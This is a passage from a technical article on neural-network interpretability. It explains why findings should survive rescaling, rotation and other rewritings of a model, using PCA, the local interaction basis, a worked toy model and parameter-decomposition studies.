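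For example, suppose two uncorrelated activations, $f_1$ and $f_2$, have mean zero and variances of 9 and 1, and the output is $f_1+6f_2$. Principal component analysis (PCA) ranks $f_1$ first because it has the larger variance, even though $f_2$ contributes 36 to the output's variance and $f_1$ contributes 9. After whitening, the gradient is $(3,6)$, so the interaction basis keeps a single direction, which is proportional to the output. If we multiply $f_1$ by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the whitened gradient is still $(3,6)$.

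This works for any invertible map $R$ of the activations. The map turns $G$ into $RGR^\top$ and $M$ into $R^{-\top}MR^{-1}$, so the product $GM$ becomes $R(GM)R^{-1}$, which has the same eigenvalues. The resulting axes are the same up to reflections, unless some eigenvalues are equal.

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tested a version that needs less compute and uses gradients to the next layer instead of the final output. On small image classifiers, it needed fewer connections between layers than PCA to preserve accuracy. In five transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113, the middle layer had about 14 irrelevant directions with PCA and three with the new basis, but the new directions were not consistently easier to interpret.

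On GPT-2 small, the method's directions were no more interpretable than PCA's. The first four tracked a token's position in the text, as PCA's did, and most of the others had no clear meaning. The team suspects that language models represent more features than they have dimensions, in which case no set of linearly independent axes can give each feature its own coordinate.

### Three claims on a toy model

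Suppose a model has two residual coordinates, an RMSNorm layer without gains, and a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C. A researcher reports that coordinate 1 carries 90% of the variance, that one head adds 5 to A's logit, and that a dictionary feature has an activation of 12 on some token.

The coordinates are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variances of 9 and 1. The unembedding vectors are $(5,1)$ for A, $(4,0)$ for B and $(0,-1)$ for C. After division by the frozen norm scale, the head contributes $(1,0)$, which adds 5, 4 and 0 to the logits for A, B and C. The feature's decoder norm is 0.1.

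To test the claims, we double the residual stream and rotate it by 45 degrees, center the unembedding, and divide the feature's strength by 4 while multiplying its decoder vector by 4. If the final residual vector was $(3,1)$ before these changes, every logit falls by the same amount, about 4.02, so the log probabilities don't change and the rewriting passes this check.

| Measurement | Original | Rewritten |
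|---|---|---|
| Variance in coordinate 1 | 90% | 50% |
| Variance along the first principal component | 90% | 90% |
| Head's contribution to A's logit | 5 | 2 |
| Head's contribution to A's logit minus B's | 1 | 1 |
| Feature's strength | 12 | 3 |
| Length added by the feature, relative to a typical residual vector | 38% | 38% |

The first claim becomes "the first principal component carries 90% of the variance". If the direction matters, the writer can add that it is $(1,0)$ in the published file. The conversion rule gives $(0.71,0.71)$ for the rotated file.

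The second statement becomes "with the norm scale frozen, this head adds 1 more to A's logit than to B's". The original was also misleading, because the head adds 4 to B's logit as well as 5 to A's.

For the third, the feature adds a vector of length $12\times0.1=1.2$, and the root-mean-square length of the residual vectors is $\sqrt{10}\approx3.16$. The researcher can therefore write that the feature "adds a vector 38% as long as a typical residual vector". If someone has built an alarm that goes off at a strength of 12, the researcher can still report that number, provided they identify the dictionary and explain how to convert the threshold, which should be 3 in the rewritten dictionary.

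### When only the file matters

For some purposes, an analyst who works with a single published checkpoint can reasonably ignore its equivalent forms, because the checkpoint's weights have useful properties that the function they compute doesn't determine. Sweeney fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B on different tasks and averaged their weights. The averaged model classified news articles with 91.2% accuracy. When Sweeney relabelled the coordinates of one copy before averaging, which did not change what that copy computed, accuracy fell to 27.0%.

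Further training also depends on the weights stored in the file. A small step of plain gradient descent changes a ReLU neuron's output by an amount proportional to the sum of its squared weights. With the same learning rate, the output therefore changes about 31 times as much with weights of 20 and 0.3 as with weights of 2 and 3.

A claim about a particular model file doesn't have to hold under other conventions, as long as it specifies the file and the loader's settings. But it can't support a broader conclusion about how language models represent something.

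### Equal outputs from different mechanisms

Two networks can give the same outputs but work differently inside. One network might compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which always equals $x$, while another copies $x$ without using any neurons. The statement "one neuron handles the positive inputs" is true of the first network but not of the second. If we required every finding to be the same for all networks with equal outputs, we would have to give up such statements.

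The audit doesn't require this. It compares only forms of a network that known rewritings can turn into each other, and no rescaling or reordering turns one of these networks into the other. The statement about the neuron passes because it stays true however we rescale the neuron. Kim and Karasan describe the aim as finding properties of the function, but a property of the mechanism can also pass their tests.

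Matching outputs are still weak evidence that a proposed explanation describes the mechanism. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use a stricter test. They split each weight matrix of a language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces that add up to the original, and train the pieces so that only a few are necessary for any one input. The output must stay nearly the same when any combination of the unnecessary pieces is wholly or partly removed. An earlier method tried random combinations, while this one searches for those that change the output most.

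Such pieces can be converted along with the model. If a rewriting replaces $W$ with $AW$, a piece $uv^\top$ becomes $(Au)v^\top$, and removing the converted piece has the same effect as removing the original did before. The audit could separately test whether training would find the same pieces again from the rewritten weights.

### Stable results that are wrong or uninformative

A score that gave every head the value 1 would pass every test in this section but be useless for choosing between heads.

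The interaction basis offers a more realistic case. One of its directions in GPT-2 small responded most strongly to "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and to surnames beginning with H. A description based on these examples did not explain the texts that activated the direction moderately, so the description was probably wrong, even though the direction itself hardly depended on the choice of coordinates.

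In the image classifier, the method found a direction that seemed to separate animals from vehicles. To check this, the researchers set each image's value along that direction to the average for its correct category. The classifier's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which supports the interpretation in a way that invariance alone could not.
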